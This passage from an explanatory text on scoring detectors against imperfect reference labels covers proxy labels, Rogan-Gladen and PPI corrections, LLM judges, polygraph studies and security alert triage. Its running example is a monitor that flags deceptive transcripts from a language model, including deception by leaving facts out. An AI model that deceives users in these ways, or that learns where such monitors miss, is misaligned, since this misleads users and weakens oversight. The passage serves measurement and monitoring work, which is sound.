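A high AUROC by the label proves even less. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows that a detector with an AUROC of 1 by the label can have any AUROC from 0 to 1 by the target. In the paper's construction, the label is positive for the half of the cases with the highest scores, and the target matches the label with probability *q*, whatever the score. The AUROC by the target is the chance that the detector scores a random case with the target above a random case without it. The first case is in the upper half with probability *q*, and the second is in the lower half with probability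 *q*. Both are true with probability *q*², and the detector then ranks the pair correctly. With probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), both cases are in the same half, and the detector ranks them correctly half the time. The total is *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*. If the label matches the target 70% of the time, a detector with an AUROC of 1 by the label has an AUROC of 0.70 by the target.

The proof shows only what is possible, and does not establish that real detectors do this badly. Xiao points out that the two AUROCs must be close if positives have nearly the same score distribution under both definitions, and negatives do too. Checking this requires cases where both the label and the target are recorded.

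### When rates by the label equal the true rates

Under some conditions a rate measured on proxy labels is exactly right. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, prove two such results. Both require that, once the target is known, the label tells us nothing more about whether the detector will raise an alert. Given this independence:

- If the label is never positive when the target is absent, the false negative rate by the label equals the true one.
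- If the label is never negative when the target is present, the false positive rate by the label equals the true one.

If the label has no false positives, every labeled positive has the target. If the detector's misses are also independent of the label's misses among cases with the target, labeled positives are as easy to detect as the ones the label missed. The detector's recall on labeled positives therefore equals its recall on all cases with the target. The label can miss any number of cases, as long as it finds enough to give a stable estimate.

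*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a reference test identifies 100 of them and no one who is healthy. A new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test finds 80 of the 100 patients the reference test identified, so its measured sensitivity is correct. Its measured specificity is too low, at 82%, because the 900 patients counted as healthy include 100 who are ill, and the 80 of them that the new test finds are counted as false positives.

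If the two tests tend to find the same ill patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 96%. The reference still has no false positives, but the patients it identifies are now mainly those the new test detects easily, and patients whom both tests miss do not count as false negatives.

A label without false positives is plausible in some fields. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* assumes that recorded diagnoses of bowel cancer are never false, although the records may miss some cases. Independence is harder to defend. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* considers it reasonable if, for example, the test and the reference work by different mechanisms. A detector trained on the label is unlikely to meet that condition. In the 10,000 transcripts, the detector flagged 90% of the deceptive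 transcripts that contained a false statement and 10% of those that did not. Among transcripts without deception, it flagged 80% of those with a false statement and about 1% of those without one.

Even when the label errs in only one direction, at least one of the two error rates measured against it will usually be wrong. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of re-offending, and used arrests as a proxy for offences. For simplicity, the paper assumed there were no false arrests, so the only label errors were people who re-offended without being caught. Measured against arrests, the false positive rate among White defendants was 23% and the false negative rate was 48%.

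Their formulas show when each error rate, measured against arrests, is also correct for offences. The false negative rate is correct only if the tool flagged 52% of the uncaught re-offenders, the same share as among those who were caught. The false positive rate is correct only if the tool flagged 23% of the uncaught re-offenders, the same share as among people with no new arrest. Because these shares differ, at least one of the published rates was wrong if anyone re-offended without being caught. The same is true of any tool unless it flags offenders and non-offenders equally often.

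Counting errors against the label can also distort comparisons between groups. Fogliato and colleagues considered a scenario in which all re-offending by Black defendants was on record, but enough White re-offenders had gone uncaught that the true re-offending rate was the same for both groups. Under most assumptions about whom the tool had flagged, the racial gaps in its error rates were larger than those calculated from arrest data.

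Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time, to see which ones the result depends on. An unrealistic assumption can make an estimate look much more certain than it is. They also tested fairness measures on 14 datasets and found that comparisons of precision between groups were more sensitive to label errors than comparisons of false positive or false negative rates.

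### Three scoring conventions

People who argue about a detector's error rate often disagree about whether an alert is correct when the label is present, when the target is present, or when it gave someone a good reason to act. Xiao draws a similar distinction for software that checks messages between AI agents for copied instructions, separating whether one message resembles another, whether it changes what a later agent does, and whether the user permitted the copying. He found that a filter based on resemblance flagged every reply in which an agent fully reproduced text the user had asked it to copy.

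Scoring by the label helps developers check whether training worked and whether a new version has broken something. It is also fast. In fraud detection, confirming that a payment was fraudulent may take a long time, while proxy signals such as unusual spending are available almost at once. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) accepts proxy labels for continuous monitoring but calls for periodic checks against real outcomes, because errors in the proxy accumulate. It also warns that fraudsters may learn to avoid the proxy signals. The label-based score can then stay high while the detector misses more fraud. More generally, scoring by the label hides inherited errors, including the 280 false accusations in the transcript example.

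Scoring against the target is useful to anyone deciding whether to buy or trust a detector, and to anyone it might wrongly flag. Resnick and colleagues recommend it whenever the truth is available and the harm of an error depends only on the truth. They note that investigators can often establish the truth for some cases, for example by taking a biopsy or following up a suspicious payment. However, the resulting rates do not show why the detector failed. A false positive rate of 3.8% could come from a bad label or from poor learning. Verdicts on the target are also hard to obtain, so the rates may be based on few cases.

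The target is sometimes a matter of opinion, such as whether a comment is offensive. Suppose a detector flags a set of comments, each of which 60% of readers would find offensive. It agrees with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time, but almost always agrees with the majority vote of a large panel. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the detector against each person separately and averaging the results, because a majority vote hides the 40% who disagree. They also find that when there is an objective truth nobody can observe, no panel size guarantees the right answer, and scoring against a larger panel can rank two detectors in the wrong order.

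Scoring by whether action was warranted matters most to the people who respond to alerts. If 60 of the 280 honest mistakes in the example were serious enough for someone to correct the answer, 200 of the 510 alerts were worth acting on, or 39%. This figure depends on the responders as well as the detector, so it would drop back to 27% if the company stopped correcting honest mistakes. Whether action is warranted can also depend on facts outside the transcript. Xiao points out that two identical transcripts may need different responses if the user had permission in only one case, and no detector that sees only the transcript can get both right. As in the kitchen example, nobody can count the misses without reviewing the unflagged cases. Reviewers also need a separate category for alerts that were correct but needed no response.

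A published evaluation should report rates by both the label and the target, because comparing them shows whether developers should work on the labels or the learning. In the example, precision is 81% by the label and 27% by the target, which suggests that the labels need improving. If both figures were 27%, developers would need to improve the learning first. The rate of warranted action is worth adding for a particular operator, but it is a poor basis for comparing detectors used by organisations with different policies.

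People can already quote a flattering figure when a developer publishes a single "false positive rate" without naming the reference label, so reporting two sets of figures does not introduce that problem. Once the target is known, target-based rates are enough for deciding whether to use the detector. Label-based rates still help developers improve it, because they can be computed for every new version without waiting for reviewers.

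Where possible, an evaluation should also include the eight counts, because a reader can't work out from the totals alone why they differ. In the example, the two false positive totals, 95 and 370, differ by 275, which is the 280 flagged honest mistakes minus the 5 correct alerts on deception by omission.

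## Obtaining reference labels and correcting for their mistakes

The example of the 10,000 transcripts unrealistically assumed that the company's reviewers knew the truth about every one. Real reviewers need a method for reaching their verdicts. Doctors call the best available method for diagnosing a condition the reference standard, and even a biopsy can miss a tumour if the needle goes into the wrong place. There is no equivalent test for deliberate deception, so the company has to choose among methods that fail in different ways.

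### Where a verdict on the target can come from

The best evidence usually comes from an independent measurement, one that works by a different mechanism from the detector. A household could check its smoke alarm against a heat sensor above the hob. A second smoke alarm would be much less useful, because burnt toast would set off both and their agreement would look like confirmation of a fire. Independent measurements are often expensive or intrusive, so people use them on only a few cases. They can also miss part of the target, as the heat sensor would if a fire started in the bin.

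Where no instrument exists, a panel of experts can read each case and decide together or by vote. The main drawback is the time this takes. If three reviewers each spend five minutes per transcript, 10,000 transcripts take 2,500 hours of work. Panels fail when the members share a misconception, defer to the most senior person, or see the detector's score before they decide.

Human reviewers also overlook defects. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently checked 80 test conversations for defects in an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They agreed on 72 conversations (90%), but defects were so rare that the two reviewers would have agreed on 74% by chance. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

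A composite rule combines several imperfect tests by a fixed formula, such as "a transcript is deceptive if either reviewer says so". It is easy to apply consistently, but someone has to run every test on every case, and the formula determines which kind of error becomes more common. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 80% of deceptive transcripts and clear 95% of the others, and err independently. The either-reviewer rule raises recall to 96% but lowers specificity to about 90%. If 2% of transcripts are deceptive, only about one in six of those the rule labels deceptive actually is. Requiring both reviewers to agree raises specificity to 99.75% but lowers recall to 64%. The detector itself must not be part of the rule, since that would score it partly against its own output.

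Sometimes later events reveal the truth, as when a cardholder disputes a payment or a patient falls ill. Waiting for them takes little labour, but the developer may have replaced the detector by then. Many outcomes are never discovered. For example, a user may never learn that a model misled them by leaving something out. People also look harder where the detector raised an alert, so later discoveries partly reflect the detector's output. A good response to an alert can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it, as with the jammed toaster.

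The cheapest option is usually LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model labels each case according to written instructions. The model can label every transcript, but its mistakes are often systematic. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with people who had chosen between answers from Claude Opus 4 and a rival chatbot. Depending on the judge and the rival, the judges agreed with people in 64% to 82% of cases where people preferred Claude's answer, but in only 44% to 74% of cases where people preferred the rival's. The samples were small, and some of the disagreements may be matters of taste.

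### Reviewing only the alerts

A team with limited time tends to review only the alerts, since it has to deal with them anyway. For the 10,000 transcripts, this would give the correct precision of 27% but no information about recall. Medical researchers have the same difficulty because, as Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, usually only people with at least one positive result get the confirmatory procedure.

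To estimate recall, the company has to review some unflagged transcripts as well. Suppose it reviews all 510 alerts and a random tenth of the rest:

| | Transcripts | Reviewed | Found deceptive | Estimated total deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 510 | 510 | 140 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 9,490 | 949 | 6 | 60 |

An analyst who pools the reviewed transcripts without weighting them will count 146 deceptive ones, of which the detector flagged 140, and report a recall of 96%. But each reviewed transcript in the second row represents ten, so the 6 misses stand for about 60, and the weighted recall is 140/200, or 70%. Pooling also makes the false positive rate look worse than it is. Among the reviewed transcripts without deception, the detector flagged 370 and left 943 unflagged, which gives a rate of 28% instead of the correct 3.8%.

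The weighted recall estimate is correct on average, but it depends on only six missed transcripts in the sample. The usual 95% interval for a count of six puts the expected number in such a sample between about 2.2 and 13.1. That corresponds to between 22 and 131 missed transcripts in total, and a recall from 86% down to 52%. To halve the width of this interval, the company would have to review about four times as many unflagged transcripts, or nearly 3,800.

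Sampling mainly from transcripts that scored just below the threshold could save effort if most misses scored close to it. In this example, however, 45 of the 60 missed transcripts mislead by omission and contain no false statement, so they may have very low scores. A sample that includes only one in a hundred low-scoring transcripts would probably contain none of them, and if it did contain one, that transcript would add a hundred to the estimated number of misses.

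A second detector can also help estimate the first one's recall if their misses are independent. Suppose the second detector finds 80 transcripts that reviewers confirm as deceptive, and the first had flagged 56 of them. The first one's recall is then about 56/80, or 70%. As with the typhoid tests, the estimate will be too high if both tend to miss the same cases.

### Confessions and the polygraph

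The company can correct for its partial review because it chose the sampling rate. Researchers who rely on cases that happened to be resolved often cannot. Studies of the polygraph, or lie detector, are an example. The machine records bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 194 studies, but only 57 met minimal scientific standards and had the data needed to estimate accuracy.

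Studies of real investigations commonly treat a confession, by the suspect or by someone else, as proof of the truth. The committee was worried about the cases without a confession, because the test result can affect who confesses. Police may press a suspect harder after a failed test, and a suspect who believes the machine works may then confess. Suspects who pass are less likely to confess, so guilty people who pass will often be missing from the data.

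The committee illustrated the effect with 300 hypothetical guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass. If 30% of those who fail and 10% of those who pass later confess, there are 60 confessions from the first group and 10 from the second. A study of cases confirmed by confession would therefore include 70 guilty people, 60 of whom failed the test, giving a recall of 86% when the true figure is 67%. If the true recall were 80%, the same confession rates would give 92%.

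In general, if *s* is the true recall and guilty people who fail are *r* times as likely to confess as guilty people who pass, then

recall among confessed cases = *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

Researchers could reverse this formula if they knew *r*, which is 3 in the committee's example. To find *r*, they would need to know how many guilty people passed the test and never confessed, but nobody has a record of them.

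A failed test can also lead police to search harder for evidence against that suspect. The committee considered this good for law enforcement but bad for measuring accuracy. It concluded that field studies are "highly likely to overestimate real-world polygraph accuracy". Some people in the field disagree. The polygraph website article *does the polygraph work* claims that the criticism of confessions fails when tested against data.

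Overstated accuracy is particularly dangerous when agencies screen whole workforces. The National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supported. If the threshold is set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail the test. If it is set so that only 39 loyal employees fail, the test misses 8 of the spies, even though it classifies more than 99.5% of the workforce correctly.

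The committee also described studies that would keep the verdict independent of the test. Examiners could log exactly when each admission came. Researchers could show the examiner dummy tracings from another person and store the real ones for later scoring. They could also have people score the charts of spies caught by other means, along with those of randomly chosen employees, without knowing which were which. A company that reviews transcripts can do something similar with little extra effort by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts and hiding the detector's scores from the reviewers.

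### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Sometimes people want to know how common the target is (its base rate) but don't need a verdict on each case. For example, the company might have a second model judge all the transcripts to estimate how often its language model deceives users. The share that this judge flags can differ from the base rate, because it includes false positives and leaves out false negatives. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen made the same point about medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and gave the adjustment now named after them.

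Let *b* be the true base rate, *R* the judge's recall and *S* its specificity. The judge flags a share *R* of the deceptive transcripts and a share 1 − *S* of the others, so the total share it flags is

*p* = *bR* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *S*)

Solving for the base rate gives

*b* = (*p* + *S* − 1) / (*R* + *S* − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of transcripts and has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It would flag 5% of transcripts if none were deceptive and 80% if all were. The observed 8% is 3 points along that range of 75 points, so the estimated base rate is 3/75, or 4%. This result depends heavily on the specificity:

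| Assumed specificity | Share flagged if nothing is deceptive | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 4% |
| 0.93 | 7% | 1.4% |
| 0.90 | 10% | −2.9% |

A negative base rate is impossible, and Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, warns that such a result is inconsistent with the assumed recall and specificity. If the judge flagged only 8% of the transcripts, its specificity on them must be at least about 0.92, allowing for chance, however few of them are deceptive.

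People usually have to estimate the judge's recall and specificity by checking its verdicts on cases with human labels, known as a calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction for language-model judges and show how to include this uncertainty. If the judge reads *n* cases, and the calibration set has *m*₀ negatives and *m*₁ positives, the variance of the estimate is approximately

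[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)²*S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₀ + *b*²*R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁] / (*R* + *S* − 1)²

With 10,000 judged transcripts and 100 human labels of each kind, the estimate in the first row of the table is 4% plus or minus 5.5 points, a range that includes zero. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Raising the number of labeled negatives to 1,000 would cut the margin to about 1.9 points, while adding positives would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues' approximate rule for dividing a fixed budget gives nearly six times as many negatives as positives in this case.

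### Latent class methods

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires the truth about at least some cases. Latent class methods try to avoid this requirement by treating the target as a hidden, or latent, property and inferring each test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published the best-known version in 1980.

Two judges who read the same transcripts can give four combinations of verdicts. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns: the base rate, and the recall and specificity of each judge. Hui and Walter's solution was to add a second group of cases with a different base rate, such as transcripts from another product. The second group adds three figures but only one unknown, its own base rate, which makes six figures for six unknowns. With three judges, one group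 is enough, because it gives seven figures for seven unknowns.

The two-group method assumes that each judge has the same recall and specificity in both groups. This assumption fails if one product makes more honest mistakes that look like lies. Both versions also assume that the judges' errors are independent once the target is known, which is harder to defend. If three language models all flag false statements, the method will treat "contains a false statement" as the hidden property. For the 10,000 transcripts, it would then estimate a base rate near 5% instead of 2%, and high accuracy for all three judges.

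Analysts may be unable to detect this from the data. When the model has as many unknowns as there are figures to fit, it can often fit perfectly whether or not its assumptions hold. Analysts can allow for correlated errors, but this adds unknowns, so they need more tests or assumptions from outside the data.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine verdicts with a few human ones, and makes no assumption about how the machine errs. The judge reads a large set of cases, and people read a random sample from the same source, which the judge also reads. The average gap between the judge's verdicts and theirs then corrects the judge's figure:

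estimated base rate = share the judge flags in the large set − (share it flags in the sample − share people find in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 transcripts. In a separate random sample of 500, it flags 43 and people find 21 deceptive. The difference is 22/500, or 4.4 percentage points, and subtracting it from 8% gives an estimated base rate of 3.6%.

The method assumes that people's verdicts are correct and that their sample is representative. If they read only alerts, the gap would say little about the other transcripts. Nor does the method always make good use of the judge. Using the formulas of Chen and colleagues, we can work out the 95% margins for a true base rate of 4%, a judge with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and 500 randomly chosen transcripts with human verdicts:

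| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | ±1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | ±1.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.8 |

The basic method does worse here than ignoring the judge, because the target is rare and the judge's false positives add noise. The tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable. With PPI++, the 10,000 machine verdicts add about as much information as 200 extra human verdicts would.

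### Which correction to use for language-model judges

Lee and colleagues favor the Rogan-Gladen correction, while Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ or a closely related method. They disagree mainly because they consider different ways of collecting human verdicts. Lee and colleagues consider a calibration set labeled earlier, whose base rate may differ from that of the new cases. In their simulations, the difference in base rates biased prediction-powered inference but not Rogan-Gladen, because the judge's recall and specificity stayed the same. Chen and colleagues consider a fresh random sample of the cases being evaluated. On real comparisons between chatbots, with human verdicts on a tenth of the cases, their Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++ and similar methods.

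If a company can afford a fresh random sample, Chen and colleagues' approach is both safer and more precise. An old calibration set is reliable only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new cases. A change in the base rate alone doesn't affect them, but the mix of negatives can change too. If the judge tends to mislabel honest mistakes as positives and these cases become more common, its specificity will fall, just as the detector's did when honest mistakes doubled.

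A company may not need a judge if people can label a random sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a less variable estimate than human verdicts alone, assuming unlimited machine verdicts. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even when half the cases are positive. A judge with 95% recall and specificity helps only when the base rate is between about 6% and 94%, so it would not help measure deception that occurs in 4% of transcripts. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on chatbot comparisons met the condition, although stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

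The Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unstable when recall and specificity add up to little more than one, because the formula divides by their sum minus one. If both are 0.55, the divisor is 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in specificity moves the estimate by almost ten percentage points when the target is rare.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates can reverse their ranking. The language model Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the shared correction made it appear 33 points worse, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points worse. Mistral could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. Separate error rates for each model gave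 an interval from 64 points worse to 53 points better, too wide to show which model was more accurate. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's recall and specificity with their intervals, and stating whether several models shared a calibration set. When these figures are poor, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

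Another response is to restrict the estimated error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the base rate together with the judge's recall and false positive rate, which they keep within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This introduces some bias but reduces noise. They report mean squared errors up to about 9% lower than those of comparable methods, with the largest gains when human labels are scarce.

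None of these methods work when the judge never reports a failure. In the coffee-ordering study, an automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When *p* is zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate cannot be above zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gate's 0% alone cannot be used to put any limit on the true rate, because the gate would report 0% whether there were no defects or it missed them all.

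Separate evidence about the gate's recall would change this. If we knew that the gate catches 20% of defective conversations, finding no failures in 100 conversations would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about 15% were defective. But in this batch, the gate caught none of the 23 known defects.

The result is better evidence of how the company had connected its software than of what language models can notice. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language-model judge in the same system had noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use its notes. The researchers were also studying their own company's product, and a single analyst provided the human verdicts for the batch of 100.

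### When the detector and the reference make the same mistakes

A correction can get the base rate exactly right and still give badly wrong error rates for the detector. Suppose the company uses a language-model judge as the reference for its 10,000 transcripts. Overall, the judge has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and people have measured both accurately. But honest mistakes confuse the judge as well as the detector. It wrongly flags 30% of the detector's 370 false alerts, compared with 4% of the other transcripts without deception. The company applies the Rogan-Gladen correction separately to the alerts and the rest:

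| | Judge flags | Corrected number deceptive | True number deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510 alerts | 223 | 263 | 140 |
| 9,490 unflagged | 427 | −63 | 60 |
| All 10,000 | 650 | 200 | 200 |

The overall figure is correct, but the company would conclude that the detector's precision is 52%, when it is really 27%. It would also round the negative number up to zero and conclude that the detector misses nothing, when its recall is 70%. Re-examining only the cases where the detector and the judge disagree would not correct the mistakes they share.

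The remedy is to have people check the judge separately on alerts and on unflagged transcripts. Among the alerts, they would find that its specificity is only 70%, and the corrected precision would fall to 27%. Correcting for the judge's mistakes is harder on the unflagged transcripts. The judge flags 4.5% of them, almost all by mistake, so an error of half a percentage point in its estimated specificity could double the estimated number of misses or reduce it to zero. Estimating the specificity even that precisely would take roughly 5,900 human verdicts, and the margin would still be too wide to be useful. The company would do better to have people search a random sample of the unflagged transcripts for deception themselves.

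Human reviewers can miss the same cases as the detector. If a model misleads a user by leaving out a fact, and the fact appears nowhere in the transcript, the detector, the judge and the human reviewer may all miss it. Corrections based on human verdicts assume those verdicts are correct, so they wouldn't recover the missed case. Adding more reviewers with the same transcript probably wouldn't help, but giving reviewers the documents the model was working from might.

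## Ruling on disputed alerts

Reviewers who have all the relevant documents and agree on what happened can still disagree about whether an alert was an error. Suppose a company wants to catch employees who steal data, and its software raises an alert when someone downloads an unusually large number of files at night. An engineer sets it off by backing up a project at her manager's request. The team that built the software will call the alert correct because she did make a large download. The analyst who spent twenty minutes investigating it will call it false because it required no action. The engineer will also call it false, because she stole nothing. An auditor who reviews the file six months later may find no record of the manager's request and refuse to rule either way.

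### Four reference labels for the same alerts

Each of these people compares the alert with a different reference label. The builder asks whether the event in the specification occurred, and the operator asks whether the alert led to useful action. The person flagged asks whether they did what the alert implies, and the auditor asks what the evidence on file can establish. Suppose the software raises 100 alerts:

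| What happened | Alerts | Builder | Operator | Person flagged | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 5 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Careless copying that someone had to stop | 15 | Correct | Correct | False | False |
| Authorised backup | 60 | Correct | False | False | False |
| Large download, no explanation found | 10 | Correct | False | False | Undetermined |
| One small download that a bug counted many times | 10 | False | False | False | False |
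| False alert share | 100 | 10% | 80% | 95% | 85% to 95% |

The false alert share ranges from 10% to 95%, although nobody disputes the facts. Further investigation could settle only the 10 unexplained downloads. The person flagged counts these as false because nobody has shown any wrongdoing, while the auditor leaves them open. Unexplained cases are also central to the dispute over gunshot alerts in New York and Chicago.

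If an alert can lead to an accusation, the company should judge it by whether the person did what they are accused of. But the builder and the operator also need to use the log, and "correct" and "false" aren't enough for all three purposes, so several industries have added other verdicts.

### Benign positives in computer security

Security operations centres are teams that watch an organisation's networks for intrusions. Many use Microsoft Sentinel, which groups alerts into incidents for analysts to investigate. Analysts could originally mark a closed incident only as a true positive or a false positive. Microsoft then made a closing reason compulsory and expanded the list to include "benign positive, suspicious but expected" and "false positive, incorrect alert logic". Analysts can also close an incident as "undetermined", according to KQL Search, a site that collects queries for such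 products.

An answer on Microsoft's support site gives the example of a penetration test, an attack that an organisation arranges to test its own defences. The suspicious activity is real but harmless. A company that separates these cases from faulty logic can see what to fix. In the backup example, it would need a list of approved backups to deal with the 60 authorised backups and a change to the software to deal with the 10 miscounted downloads.

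For Defender, another of its security products, Microsoft defines a true positive as an alert that the analyst believes indicates a real threat and wants to receive again. This definition combines two questions, so an analyst who believes an attack was real but too trivial to hear about again has no obvious category. Misclassified alerts can also affect the product, because Microsoft uses customers' classifications as feedback on detection quality.

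A vendor could use this scheme to make a detector look better than it is, by counting benign positives as correct and reporting only the errors of logic. For the 100 alerts, this gives the builder's 10%. A rule that flagged every download would get 0%, because every alert would follow a real download. A report should therefore give the number of benign positives next to the number of false positives. Customers can also misuse the category, by closing an awkward incident as "expected" without checking whether anyone expected it.

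Many analysts count benign positives as false positives. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. The figure in the title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false positives. Other interviewees distinguished false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from what one called "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. For example, some rules correctly detect outdated versions of Java at companies that have chosen to keep many of them. The study concludes, from interviews rather than a count of alarms, that the 99% consists mostly of benign triggers and does not necessarily measure how well the technology works.

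Some alerts are hard to classify even with the extra category. One interviewee had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to enter it into web forms, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. This alert is a benign trigger if the specification is the text of the rule, because the words were there, but it is faulty logic if the specification is an attempt to run a database command.

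Failed attacks also need a ruling. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from one centre and treated attempts as a separate category. An alert about a failed attempt is correct if the detector's target is hostile activity, but an operator who has nothing to repair may see it as noise.

The right verdict often depends on facts that the analyst doesn't have. At one of the centres that Alahmadi and colleagues studied, analysts investigated a flood of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Until they learned this, "undetermined" was the only verdict they could support. Analysts may also feel pressure to rule a particular way. Those who worked for outside customers described passing on doubtful alarms to be safe, partly because missing an attack could make them look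 incompetent.

Even a correct verdict may be hard for an auditor to check. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 employees of a security centre to judge real alarms from their own workplace and explain each decision. The employees made the correct decision 83% of the time but rarely gave a correct justification. An auditor would not see this problem in a log that records only verdicts.

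### Effective false positives

Google defines false positives from its static analysis tools, which look for mistakes in code without running it, by what developers do after a warning. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning after which developers took no positive action. By this definition, a correct warning is an effective false positive if the developer doesn't understand it and does nothing, while an incorrect warning isn't one if the developer changes the code anyway to make it easier to read.

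This definition can reveal problems unrelated to detection. In 2014, Google added a check for code that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported that the check was wrong because the text had as many placeholders as arguments. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the developers had used others. When the team added this explanation to the warning, the complaints stopped. The rate of effective false positives presumably fell, although the check flagged the same code as before.

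The share of effective false positives depends on what counts as positive action. During a week in 2009, Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from the tool FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings, but fixed the code for only 16%. The share is 56% if filing a report counts as action and 84% if only a fix does. Sadowski and colleagues say that many of the warnings identified real bugs that were not important enough to fix.

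Google allows up to 10% effective false positives for warnings shown during code review. The lead author chose this limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to suit developers. To monitor it, the team compares clicks on the "Not useful" and "Please fix" buttons. In early 2018, "Not useful" received about 250 clicks a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000, a ratio of about 5%. However, the ratio omits warnings that people ignored without clicking either button, which also count as effective false positives under the definition.

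An organisation can improve this measure by making people comply with alerts. Google's reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, including automated ones, so some authors may change correct code to get it approved. An AI coding agent that obeyed every warning would bring the rate to zero. Sonar, a company that sells a code-analysis tool, warns that an agent forced to "fix" a problem that doesn't exist can introduce real bugs. Sonar reports a "false positive rate" of 3.2% for its own tool in 2025, based on 137 million issues that users reviewed. This is a false alert share, and it excludes issues that nobody reviewed.

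Whether people acted on an alert is a particularly poor standard for judging it when they may have been wrong to ignore it. In 2013, thieves installed software on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's new detection system caught the software and one security team forwarded the alarm, but a second team ignored it. By Google's definition this was an effective false positive, even though it was the alert the company needed. The definition works better at Google because ignoring most warnings there does little harm and the team wants to know which ones annoy people.

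### Hospital alarms that need no response

Hospital bedside monitors produce many alarms that are technically true but need no response. Clinicians call these alarms non-actionable. Suppose a monitor sounds when a patient's blood oxygen falls below 90%, and a sleeping patient dips to 89% for five seconds before recovering. The reading was accurate, but the nurse has nothing to do. If the sensor slips off the patient's finger instead, the low reading is wrong, but the nurse still has to act because the patient is unmonitored until someone reattaches it.

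If a hospital records separately whether each alarm was accurate and whether it required action, it can see which alarms a short delay or a lower limit might prevent, and which need a better sensor. The hospital would still have to check that the change doesn't delay the response to patients who need help.

Reviewers should decide what a nurse ought to have done with the information available when the alarm sounded, since a patient who recovered without help may still have needed checking. A manufacturer that counts every accurate reading as a success could make its monitor look better than it is. A hospital that records an alarm as non-actionable whenever nobody responded could mislead itself, because on a short-staffed ward some of those patients needed help.

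### Re-examining only the disagreements

Correcting reference labels only where they disagree with the detector inflates the detector's score, even if a better-informed reviewer decides each case and is never wrong. The bias comes from the choice of which cases to review.

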